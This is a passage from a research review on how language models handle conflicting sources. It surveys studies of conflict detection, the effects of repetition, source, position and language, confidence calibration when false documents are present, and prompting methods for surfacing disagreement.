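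Luo and colleagues also put the documents into more realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. In these tasks, whether the models flagged a false claim depended most on how plausible it was. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They were about as likely to flag a conflict in a high-stakes task as in a low-stakes one. GPT-5.4 tended to carry out the request and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the stakes were high. So the newer models do flag conflicts, but mostly when the error is one that a careful reader might have spotted without help. The models, not experts, rated the claims' plausibility, and they occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct.

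*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap between recognising a conflict and reporting it when models were instructed to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether both could be satisfied, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses. When just given a task to do, they acknowledged it in 22%, mentioned some tension in another 36% and ignored it in 42%. The gap was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised the conflict in nearly all of the direct checks. Models may treat conflicting instructions differently from conflicting sources, but the result makes it less likely that a model's silence always means it failed to notice the conflict.

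Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, looked for this gap inside a model. They used FaithEval's inconsistent-context task, in which each question comes with two documents that give incompatible answers. They mainly studied Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, and could tell from its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) which document its answer followed, with an AUROC of 0.994. Shifting the activations in one direction raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and shifting them in the other direction lowered it to 32.2%. Shifts in a random direction had almost no effect.

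The signal for whether the model would mention the disagreement was weaker and appeared in a later layer. Choosing a document and telling the user about the conflict therefore seem to be separate steps, at least in this model. Qwen 0.8B described the disagreement in only 35.3% of cases, even when the prompt told it to describe any it found. Assefa and Cho took 109 cases where this prompt had failed and the model didn't know the answer from memory, and shifted the model's activations towards disclosure. The model then acknowledged the conflict in up to 46 of them. They did not repeat this last experiment on a second model, so it is unclear whether the shift would have the same effect in larger models.

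Models may also miss some kinds of disagreement more than others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) measured how completely 32 models recalled known disagreements between sources. On average, they gave a complete account in 38.9% of cases when the sources measured or estimated something differently, 30.5% when they used different definitions or scopes, 18.3% for changes over time, and 18.0% for direct contradictions between reports. Because the study tested recall, a low figure may mean that the models lacked information about one side, rather than that they had it and left it out.

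### What decides which answer the model gives?

Repetition has the most consistent effect. All ten models that Kurfalı and Östling tested in full favoured a statement that appeared five times over one that appeared once. The size of the effect depends on how it is measured. In the baseline arrangement, showing a statement five times instead of once multiplied its odds of selection, measured by token probabilities, by 63 in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 2.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. In Llama 3.3 70B's written answers, the factor was 138. Across the eight open models, the two methods picked the same name only 68% of the time on average, so these results are weak evidence of which model is most susceptible.

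To separate the effect of a source from everything else that draws a model to an answer, Schuster and colleagues compare two versions of the same question. In one, the two tables have no sources. In the other, each table names its source. Source preference is the resulting change in the probability of answer A, counting only the probabilities of A and B:

$$\text{SP}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

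Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.60 when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user. SP is then 0.10, or 10 percentage points in favour of the agency. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 would give the same SP, so the measure separates the source's influence from the model's initial preference, but it doesn't show whether the answer changed. Schuster and colleagues averaged SP over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders so that any preference for the first table would cancel out.

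By this measure, 11 of the 13 models preferred institutions to individuals. Models also favored newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. Repetition overrode the preference for the government when a social media claim appeared in two tables and the government's claim in one. The average shift was 33.9 points when the two tables named different users and 30.0 points when both named the same user. When a single table named both users, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government's claim. The models were evidently responding to the repeated text much more than to the number of people making the claim.

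The effect of position varies by model. When the three statements stood slightly apart near the end of the text, Gemma 2 27B favoured the last one 96% of the time, while Qwen2.5 7B showed little preference for any position. Qwen2.5 32B sometimes explained its choice, and it gave opposite reasons for two versions of the same document, choosing the most recent statement in one and the most frequent in the other. Position can also distort a test. FaithEval's inconsistent-context items put the document with the original answer first, so a model that always used the first document would appear to recognise the truth. Assefa and Cho checked for this by swapping the order of the documents.

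Even the sound or spelling of an answer can affect whether a model chooses it. When Kurfalı and Östling asked Llama 3.1 8B about the capital of Xaltruvia, its odds of choosing Zequarith were less than a tenth of its odds of choosing Dralveth, although both names are meaningless. They suggest that this could be a problem in specialised fields, where a model may pass over an unfamiliar technical term.

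The language of the conflicting statements also affects which one a model follows. Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two statements, left everything else in place and checked whether the model's answer changed with the language. In the longest collections, GPT-5-mini followed the English statement both before and after the swap in 93 of 120 comparisons between English and Russian, and the Russian statement both times in only 4. Across the twelve models, every other language was favoured over Russian at every length, although the models had no corresponding trouble finding facts in collections written entirely in Russian. Several models also favoured the language of the question. GPT-5-nano, for example, chose the Russian statement almost only when the question was in Russian.

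Östling and Kurfalı play this down, concluding that other factors decided at least 90% of cases. But they compare the count for a single language pair, at most 97, with the 1,200 comparisons for all ten pairs. Each pair had only 120, so for some models and languages the effect is far larger than they suggest. They do warn that someone spreading disinformation could exploit the effect by choosing the language of a false claim.

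Agreement with a model's stored knowledge matters most when the context contains both sides of a conflict. According to Schuster and colleagues, Xie and colleagues found that models given conflicting passages favor the one that agrees with their stored knowledge. When the context contains only the opposing side, as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, models usually follow a plausible document. A model's answer can therefore depend on whether the search returned a page that supports its stored knowledge, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether it did.

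## Does a model's confidence fall when its sources conflict?

An answer that doesn't mention a conflict between sources would do less harm if it came with low confidence, because the reader could treat it with caution or the system could withhold it. In experiments to date, confidence tends to fall when a false document is added to a correct one, but much less than accuracy does. When the false document is the only one in the context, many models are almost as confident as they are with a correct one.

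### The same health question with five contexts

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Its health questions come from *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), which has 920 items, each with a yes-or-no question, a web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. For "Can coffee help you lose weight?", one page recommends green coffee for weight loss and the other's answer is "Of Course Not!" The correct answers are based on scientific studies, and for this question the answer is yes. The pages average 2,347 words, and many are informal texts for consumers rather than medical literature.

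Han and colleagues asked each question without a page, with the correct page alone, with the false page alone, and with both pages in either order. The models could answer only YES or NO. Confidence is the token probability of the chosen answer after scaling the probabilities of YES and NO to add up to 1, so it can't fall below 50%. The table gives averages over the six models. The confidence figure for the false page alone follows from the shifts Han and colleagues report between the other conditions.

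| Context | Accuracy | Confidence, relative to the correct page alone | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 82.4% | not reported | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 0 | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| False page | 42.5% | −5.4 points | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Correct page, then false page | 82.5% | −4.8 points | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| False page, then correct page | 71.4% | −6.0 points | 0.168 | 0.654 |

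Replacing the correct page with the false one lowered the models' accuracy by 49 points but their confidence by only about 5 points. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 41.1% while confidence fell by about one point. The average Brier score with the false page was 0.474, worse than the 0.25 a model would have scored by writing "50%" on every answer. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing.

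Since the models got 82.4% of the questions right without a page, the false page usually contradicted their stored knowledge. This context-memory conflict barely affected their confidence, partly because the prompt was to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that follows this instruction can rightly be certain of what the page claims, but a user who sees "95%" will take it as the chance that the answer is true.

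Models varied widely around the averages for the two mixed contexts. Meditron3-8B, a medical version of Llama, and Qwen3.5-9B lost 8 to 11 points of confidence when a false page was added to the correct one. Their ECE stayed below 0.05 in both orders, so even small models can be well calibrated when the contradiction is in their context. The other four had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.26 when the false page came first. With only the false page, Meditron3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were also badly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.316 and 0.435.

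### Confidence follows the winning document

A model's confidence doesn't always fall when its sources conflict. Han and colleagues found that adding a false page to the correct one lowered confidence in all six models. But when they added the correct page in front of the false one, four of the six became more confident. They conclude that uncertainty often tracks which document dominates the answer, not whether the documents contradict each other.

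They measured certainty partly by the margin, which for a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the odds of the chosen answer:

$$m=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the confidence. The margin reveals changes that are invisible in percentages. A rise in confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% looks negligible, but it multiplies the odds by ten and raises the margin from 6.9 to 9.2. In Qwen3-8B, adding the correct page in front of the false one raised confidence by only 2.5 points on average and the margin by 3.9.

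A rise of this kind can be correct. Suppose stored knowledge gives A a probability of 0.7, and a source that is right 80% of the time gives B. Under the earlier rule for weighing sources, B then has a probability of 0.63. If a second, equally reliable source gives A, the two sources cancel out and A returns to 0.70. The best answer has changed from B to A and is more certain than before, even though the sources disagree. On the same assumptions, the falls in confidence seem too small. When stored knowledge and one source both favour A, its probability is 0.90, and an equally reliable source that contradicts them should lower it by 20 points. The models' confidence fell by 5 or 6 points on average. The example's reliabilities are invented, so this comparison is rough.

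Such reasoning cannot justify changing an answer when the same two pages swap places. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in 11.4% of cases and Phi-4 in 25.2%, with an average of 18.6% across the models. Because there are only two possible answers, these rates and the difference in accuracy between the two orders determine how often a model followed the first page in both orders, and how often it followed the last. Phi-4 was 19.3 points more accurate with the correct page first, so it must have followed the first page in both orders on about 22% of the questions and the last page in both orders on about 3%. Qwen3.5-9B followed the first page in both orders on about 7% and the last on about 5%, and its difference in accuracy between the orders was not statistically significant. Averaged over the models, putting the false page first lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and confidence by 1.1 points.

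In one extreme case, Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It answered yes when the correct page came first and no when the false page came first, both times with a confidence that rounds to 100%. Adding the false page after the correct one raised its odds for yes from about 370:1 to about 12,600:1. The correct page says that workouts raise protective HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, another blood fat, while the false page says that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol". These statements are nearly compatible, which should have been a further reason for doubt.

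Larger models are also sensitive to order. Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.5% for GPT-4o with the correct page first and 81.1% with it last. Han and colleagues tested only open models, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o's confidence reacts any better. Not every model favors the first page. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better in the earlier study when the correct page came last. Small differences between models on this test mean little, because even the same model can give different results in different studies. Meditron3-8B showed almost no order effect for Zhang and colleagues but a difference of 7.2 points for Han and colleagues, who used the same prompt wording. Llama-3.1-8B, given the correct page alone, scored 70.0% in the earlier study and 82.8% in the later one. The later study wrapped prompts in the models' chat format where one was available, which may explain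 the gap.

### Adding the risk of a confident error

If confidence is unreliable, a system that answers only when confidence is high is unreliable too. When the context contained only the false page, the most confident quarter of answers was on average 2.1 points less accurate than the full set. When the false page came first and the correct one second, the most confident quarter was more accurate than the full set, but only by 9.7 points.

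Han and colleagues therefore added a second ingredient. They trained a small classifier to estimate the risk $r$ that an answer is wrong even though the model's confidence in it exceeds 0.7. The classifier receives the model's confidence and margin, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the question and the documents. The score combines confidence and risk:

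$$s=(1-a)\,c-a\,r$$

The system ranks its answers by $s$, gives the top-ranked ones and abstains on the rest. The score equals confidence when $a=0$ and depends only on risk when $a=1$. Han and colleagues mostly used $a=0.5$. An answer with confidence $c=0.95$ and risk $r=0.8$ then scores $0.475-0.40=0.075$, while one with $c=0.75$ and $r=0.1$ scores $0.375-0.05=0.325$. The second answer ranks well above the first, even though its confidence is lower. Any $a$ above about 0.22 puts these two answers in the same order.

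The next table shows the average accuracy on the questions that the system answered, using either confidence or the combined score to choose them.

| Target share of questions answered | False page alone: confidence | False page alone: combined score | False page first: confidence | False page first: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
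| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

The gains reached 33 points with the false page alone and 14 points with the false page first, but when the false page was the only one, more than a quarter of the answers in the most selective group were still wrong. Both components matter when the pages conflict. Ranking by risk alone still beat ranking by confidence there, but by only 5.4 points at the 25% target.

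The two methods did not always answer the same share of questions. At the 25% target with the false page alone, the combined score answered 22% on average and confidence answered 39%. The largest gain, 50 points for Phi-4, compares answers to 17% of the questions with answers to 34%. In the models where the shares were nearly equal, the gain at that target was still about 33 points with the false page alone and about 13 with the false page first. The samples are small, since the test portion held 184 items and a quarter of it is only 46 answers per model.

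A more serious problem is that Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition. The classifier for the false page alone had seen only cases in which the page was false. A real system doesn't know which condition it is in, and if it did, it could discard the false page. They also tried what they call a cross-condition predictor, which learned from a different label, namely whether confidence had dropped by more than 30 points compared with the correct page alone. Its AUROC was 0.460 with the false page alone and 0.581 with the false page first, compared with 0.718 and 0.725 for the main classifier. This poor result indicates that a large drop in confidence is a bad guide to errors. It doesn't test whether the main classifier transfers from one condition to another, so how well that classifier would work on a mixture of conditions remains unknown.

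The dataset may also have made the task easier than it looks. Its 920 items contain only 81 different questions, each repeated about eleven times with different pages. Han and colleagues split the items 80/20 into training and test portions, but they don't mention keeping all the items for a question in the same portion. If the split was random, nearly every test question also occurred in training. The classifier receives a representation of the question, so it could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong instead of how to recognise conflicting evidence. Testing it on new questions would show whether this happened. The correct answer is also "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would be more accurate than the models were on average when the false page came first.

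### Confidence that the model writes down

Most users see words rather than token probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages found by an ordinary search component, then asked them to write a confidence percentage with each answer. Expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over four question sets, ranged from 0.409 for Llama-3.1-8B with a keyword search to 0.583 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a search by meaning. ECE was lowest on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions (0.167 to 0.270), and highest on Bamboogle, whose questions require several facts (0.566 to 0.760).

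These figures show that verbal confidence is poorly calibrated in ordinary retrieval, but they don't show that conflict is the cause, because the search may have missed the answer. To separate these possible causes, Liu and colleagues gave the models one passage with the correct answer and added two passages of a single kind, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The table gives ECE for two of the models, averaged over the four sets of questions. The ranges cover the three possible positions of the correct passage.

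| Passages in the context | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Plus two on the topic, without the answer | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| Plus two on unrelated topics | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| Plus two with a false answer | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

Average confidence was about the same with and without the false passages on the two question sets for which Liu and colleagues plotted it. The rise in ECE must therefore come almost entirely from the fall in accuracy. The false passages also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC from 0.684 to 0.431 when the correct passage came first, so its wrong answers tended to come with higher percentages than its right ones.

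In one of their examples, a model identified a conflict but still reported high confidence. The question was about the home planet of Maggie's father in the television series *The Simpsons*. The correct passage gave Rigel VII, and the two false ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama-3.1-8B's response noted that the passages conflicted, chose Omicron Persei 8 because that passage seemed the most direct, and gave 80% confidence. With no other evidence and no reason to trust one passage over another, confidence in each answer should be about 33%.

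When Liu and colleagues instead added unhelpful passages, whether on the topic or unrelated to it, average confidence went up, although nothing in them supported the answer. The models evidently responded more to the amount of text than to its content. A system that retrieves more passages to be safe may therefore make its model sound surer without improving the evidence.

The position of the correct passage mattered here too, but Llama-3.1-8B had its lowest ECE when that passage came last, whereas in the health experiment the same model did better when the correct page came first. The tasks differ in many ways, including the length of the texts and that Liu and colleagues let the models reason before answering. Given these opposite results, it would be unwise to rely on always putting the most trusted source in the same place.

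Liu and colleagues' experiment has its own bias, because the two false passages outnumber the correct one. When both false passages gave the same wrong answer, a careful reader with no other knowledge might also have chosen it, though the conflict would almost certainly have made them less confident. The experiment also used short factual questions and passages written for the purpose, and it left out larger models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be less confident when passages conflict.

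### Misleading text with nothing to oppose it

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) looked for signs of hesitation in single tokens when a model gives up a correct answer because of something it reads. They took questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages so that they pointed to a wrong answer. Three open models, Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. The most relevant comparison here is on the questions that a model usually got right without a passage and usually got wrong with the misleading one.

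On those questions, the distribution of uncertainty narrowed and shifted towards lower values, most strongly in Gemma3-12B. Uncertainty also fell when a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones, so a fall in uncertainty is little help in telling whether the passage helped or harmed. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, uncertainty stayed roughly level when the misleading passage led it to a wrong answer, which is better than a fall but still gives no warning. An earlier version of this work had the blunter title *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*.

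Their measure of uncertainty is not the same as a low token probability. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score. If $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the $K$ highest scores at one step, the uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

With $K=2$, scores of 20 and 18 give $u=2/40=0.05$, and scores of 30 and 28 give $u=2/60\approx0.033$. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between their scores. Part of the fall in uncertainty could therefore come from higher scores overall, for example because the model is copying a name from the passage. The prompt encouraged copying, since it instructed the models to answer only from the sources and to say so if the information was missing. No prompt included an opposing source, so the experiment tests only context-memory conflict.

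Zhou and colleagues then trained classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict whether an answer was correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.733 in Gemma3-12B, against 0.545 for the average token probability. On trivia questions, they did only slightly better (0.818 against 0.806). The researchers motivate this test with cases where a model relies on stored knowledge, so the results don't show that the classifiers would catch errors caused by a misleading passage.

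An earlier study, *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, suggests that false information suppresses a model's doubt when it is repeated. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) put a false statement before trivia questions that a model had answered correctly. For example, they put "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" before the question of who directed that film. A single false statement raised the models' uncertainty about their wrong answers by up to 56.6%. Repeating the statement up to ten times lowered that uncertainty, at the extreme to 52.8% below its level without any false statement.

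Accuracy kept falling as the false statement was repeated. GPT-4o answered 98.7% of its questions correctly without the false statement, 92.1% after seeing it once and 68.7% after seeing it ten times. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 35.9% and then to 15.8%. A random fact unrelated to the question produced the highest uncertainty but reduced accuracy much less, and GPT-4o still answered 95.8% correctly. A system that abstained when uncertainty was high would have withheld many correct answers and given many wrong ones caused by repeated false statements. Fastowski and Kasneci therefore advise against using uncertainty to detect such manipulation.

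The average at each number of repetitions covers only the answers that were wrong at that point, and more answers are wrong as repetitions increase. The drop in uncertainty may therefore come partly from averaging over different questions, rather than from the models becoming more certain about the same ones. All four models are also old. But the result agrees with newer work on persuasion in conversations. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarizes work by other researchers, who found that the token probability of a model's answer can rise when a user persuades it to give a wrong one.

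### Do words or token probabilities give the better warning?

Verbal and token-probability confidence fail in similar ways when sources conflict, but they measure different quantities. Liu and colleagues compared the two directly, using sets of three passages with varying mixtures of correct, false and unhelpful text. The verbal measure was the percentage the model wrote, and the token-probability measure was the probability it gave to "True" when judging its own answer.

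| Model | AUROC, written percentage | AUROC, probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.605 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.564 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.657 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.654 | 0.574 |

The written percentage separated right from wrong answers better in all four models. It also had the lower ECE in three of them, though at 0.37 to 0.41 it was still very poor.

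Research on verbal confidence in general points to a different ranking. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that verbal confidence in four models was a much better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities tracked correctness more closely. The difference between the two measures also appeared in four reasoning models. If this also holds when sources conflict, it would explain the reply about Omicron Persei 8, where the 80% may have reflected the model's commitment to its answer rather than the quality of the evidence.

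Researchers are still studying where verbal confidence comes from. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, contrasts two accounts. The first is that a model reads off the strength of the signal that produced the answer. The second is that it evaluates the answer separately, using partly different information. Under the first account, a dominant document could distort verbal confidence as easily as it distorts token probabilities, whereas under the second, a contradiction between sources could still lower the model's confidence.

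Many small models give confidence percentages that vary too little to show whether their sources conflict. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right.

It is also too early to say whether a model's stated confidence is better or worse than its token probability, because the result depends on how researchers measure the token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers and written percentages of five open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which kind of confidence had the better AUROC. The health experiment measured the probability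 of YES or NO directly after the documents, while Liu and colleagues measured the probability of "True" after a finished answer. Their figures therefore can't be compared to decide whether a system should rely on a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities when sources conflict.

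## How much can instructions in the prompt achieve?

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get a model to state uncertainty, because it requires no training and works on commercial models whose internals are secret. The main kinds of instruction, which researchers often combine, are listed below.

| Instruction | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Warn that sources may be wrong | "The text below may contain false information." |
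| Compare the sources before answering | "List each source's answer, check whether they agree, then reply." |
| Name the conflict and attribute each answer | "If the sources disagree, give each answer and its source." |
| Abstain if the conflict remains unresolved | "If you can't tell which source is right, say that you don't know." |
| State a probability | "How likely is it, from 0 to 1, that this text contradicts your answer?" |

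A stated probability can refer to different things. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, one prompt gives the model a retrieved text and the answer from its stored knowledge, and asks for the probability that the text contradicts that answer. A reply of 0.95 means the two almost certainly conflict, but it doesn't show which is right. A program can use this number to start a further check, but a user could easily mistake it for confidence in the answer.

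### More hedging, better detection or more correct answers?

An instruction can change how often a model hedges, how well it recognises real conflicts and how often its answers are right. These outcomes are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions, 20 of them with conflicting sources, and the answer it favours is right 75 times regardless of the prompt.

| Instruction | Replies that signal doubt | On the 20 questions with a conflict | On the 80 without | Correct answers |
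|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 75 |
| "Be cautious" | 60 | 12 (60%) | 48 (60%) | 75 |
| "Name any conflict" | 18 | 14 (70%) | 4 (5%) | 75 |

The instruction "Be cautious" makes the model hedge six times as often, but the hedges are equally common with and without a conflict, so readers can't tell from a hedge whether the sources conflict. Recall, the share of real conflicts that the model signals, rises from 10% to 60%. Precision, the share of its signals that point to a real conflict, stays at 20%, the same as signalling at random. With "Name any conflict", recall is 70% and precision is 78%. Reporting only recall would hide most of the difference between the two instructions.

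Vague wording can hide a conflict. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose sources put the rise in global temperature at 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C. The model replied that temperatures had risen by between 0.45 and 0.8 °C, which sounds careful but presents two incompatible figures as a range.

### Detect, locate and give both answers

In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed an early scheme for handling context-memory conflict. They argued that a model should recognise the conflict, locate the disputed information and give a separate answer from each side. To test this, they had GPT-3.5 write a short text on each of 9,083 subjects and treated these texts as its stored knowledge. They then made a conflicting version of each text by replacing either the subject itself or a detail,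 such as a name or date.

When asked simply whether a text conflicted with its own knowledge, GPT-3.5 detected only 14.4% of the conflicts, though it almost never raised a false alarm. Reasoning step by step raised recall to 63.9%. A more detailed prompt had the model list facts about the subject, compare them with the text sentence by sentence, and then check the remaining sentences against its other knowledge. Recall rose to 72.8%, but precision fell from 99.8% to 89.3%.

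That loss of precision would matter a great deal in ordinary use. The paired design implies that half the test texts contained a conflict. If so, the new prompt raised a false alarm on about 9% of the unaltered texts, compared with about 0.1% for plain step-by-step reasoning. If only one text in twenty contained a conflict, about 70% of the new prompt's alarms would be false.

The model found it harder to locate the conflict, which meant judging whether the text contradicted its knowledge on the specific point in a question. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised recall from 15.1% to 86.0%, but about 60% of the conflicts it reported weren't real. A prompt that made the model ask and answer smaller questions first gave the best balance, with 47.4% recall and 89.8% precision. Wang and colleagues' own prompt for this task did worse than that prompt on both measures.

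The last task was to answer each question twice, once from the text and once from stored knowledge. With a bare instruction, GPT-3.5 got both answers right 3.1% of the time. A prompt that separated the two requests with words such as "solely" and "disregard", and repeated the question between them, raised this to 56.9%. GPT-4 reached 65.6% with a prompt that made it write out relevant knowledge first. An answer counted as right if it matched its source, so the task didn't test whether the models knew which answer was true.

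Small changes in wording could have large effects. When Wang and colleagues used prompts with worked examples and asked whether the text was consistent with the model's knowledge, instead of whether it conflicted with it, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 0.529 to 0.734 for detecting conflicts but fell from 0.541 to 0.143 for locating them. Performance was broadly stable across phrasings only for the prompts with step-by-step reasoning, although the researchers describe it as broadly stable in general. With those prompts, F1 stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for detection and between 0.55 and 0.67 for location.

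### Naming the conflict and its sources

Telling models to look for contradictions between two passages helps some much more than others. Hou and colleagues gave five models 48 pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages, with and without such an instruction. The instruction raised Llama-3-70B's correct replies from 5 to 21, but GPT-4 Turbo's only from 3 to 5. Of Llama's 16 additional correct replies, 14 concerned explicit conflicts. The instruction helped little with conflicts the model had to work out, such as one about the survivors of the Lusitania.

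*Adaptive Question Answering* (Shaier, Kobren and Ogren, 2024) also tested whether five open models from 2023 would cite their sources. The prompts contained one to five worked examples in the form "According to Document 1 the answer is X. According to Document 2 the answer is Y." Without examples, Llama 2 70B gave both answers to 4.3% of ambiguous questions and never cited a document. With three examples, it gave both answers to 35.4% and produced 48.3% of the expected citations.

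The gains were larger when the two documents were identical except for one name, but much of the difference came from the near-duplicate text. Llama 2 7B gave both answers to 76.4% of these questions, and to 56.0% after Shaier and colleagues had the documents paraphrased. Their hardest test put up to 14 documents in the context, and the model had to combine several of them to reach each of three rival answers. Llama 2 13B gave all three answers 2.6% of the time with the examples and 3.5% without them. Five long examples made the prompt too long for most models' context, which cut off the actual question, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

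On questions without a conflict, the three-example prompt lowered accuracy in four of the five models, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The actual drop may be larger, because the scoring counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, even if the model had also invented a second answer.

A model can also cite its sources without judging them. Llama 2 70B was asked who had the idea of a separate Muslim state in India and was given two documents, one with the name of Joe Kennedy III, an American politician, planted in it. Without examples, the model named Syed Ahmad Khan, a nineteenth-century Muslim reformer. With examples, it attributed one name to each document and didn't indicate that one was absurd, so the reader learned of the conflict but got a worse answer.

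The best evidence that instructions improve detection comes from Nachshoni and colleagues, who tested eight models on 269 questions about climate and health with naturally conflicting passages. Their basic prompt was to give every distinct answer in one sentence. The other added an instruction to indicate neutrally which answers conflict. An automated grader checked each pair of answers, so a general remark that "sources disagree" wasn't enough.

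The added sentence raised recall in all eight models. Recall rose from 67.8% to 84.4% in OpenAI's o3, from 37.8% to 65.4% in GPT-4o, and from 54.7% to 62.2% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained the least. Precision had been between 80% and 86% and changed by between −6.8 and +1.9 points, so the models found more real conflicts instead of just hedging more. The improvement was smallest, from 46.0% to 53.3% on average, when some answers conflicted and others were compatible.

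But all of these questions contained at least one conflict. For the 408 questions without one, Nachshoni and colleagues report how well four of the models answered, but not how often the models announced a conflict that didn't exist. Answer quality fell by 5.5 points in DeepSeek-R1 and by about a point or less in the other three. The researchers had noticed while building the dataset that even top models often marked conflicts where there were none, so the rate of false reports may not be negligible.

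Resolving conflicts in context was still an open problem in September 2026. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples of six types of conflict, including implicit ones that require several steps of reasoning. They concluded that the models still fall short, but found signs that the models have a "latent awareness" of conflicts. If this awareness is reliable, better instructions might get models to express more of it in their answers.

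### ConflictScore: contested claims in longer texts

A long text can acknowledge one disagreement and omit several others. *ConflictScore* therefore evaluates each claim separately, using a language model to label each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, so a document reporting either effect would support the claim that coffee improves alertness but may disturb sleep.

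If $d_j^+$ documents support claim $j$ and $d_j^-$ contradict it, the two scores for a text with $m$ claims are

$$\text{CS-C}=\frac{\text{number of claims with } d_j^+>0 \text{ and } d_j^->0}{m}$$

$$\text{CS-R}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{d_j^-}{d_j^++d_j^-}$$

CS-C is the share of contested claims, and CS-R is the average share of relevant documents that contradict a claim. Lower is better for both. In one example, the reply is a single claim, that IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than its predecessor. One document supports this and five contradict it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 5/6, or 0.83. A claim that every document contradicts has a CS-R of 1 but doesn't count towards CS-C, so an invented claim can look harmless when judged by CS-C alone.

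The labelling works well on single claims. On 2,293 test claims, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 90.1% of the contested ones, and 98.0% of the claims it flagged were contested. It was less reliable on questions of opinion, where it flagged about one in six uncontested claims.

The paper then tests prompts on 100 sets of web pages that disagree on a controversial question, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. For each set, three models each wrote a report of up to three paragraphs on the subject. The plain prompt didn't mention disagreement. The "balanced" prompt asked the model to hedge, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. The "super-balanced" prompt gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the documents agreed.

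| Model | Plain: CS-C / CS-R | Balanced: CS-C / CS-R | Super-balanced: CS-C / CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 / 0.146 | 0.504 / 0.142 | 0.502 / 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 / 0.152 | 0.510 / 0.145 | 0.512 / 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 / 0.171 | 0.520 / 0.164 | 0.558 / 0.185 |

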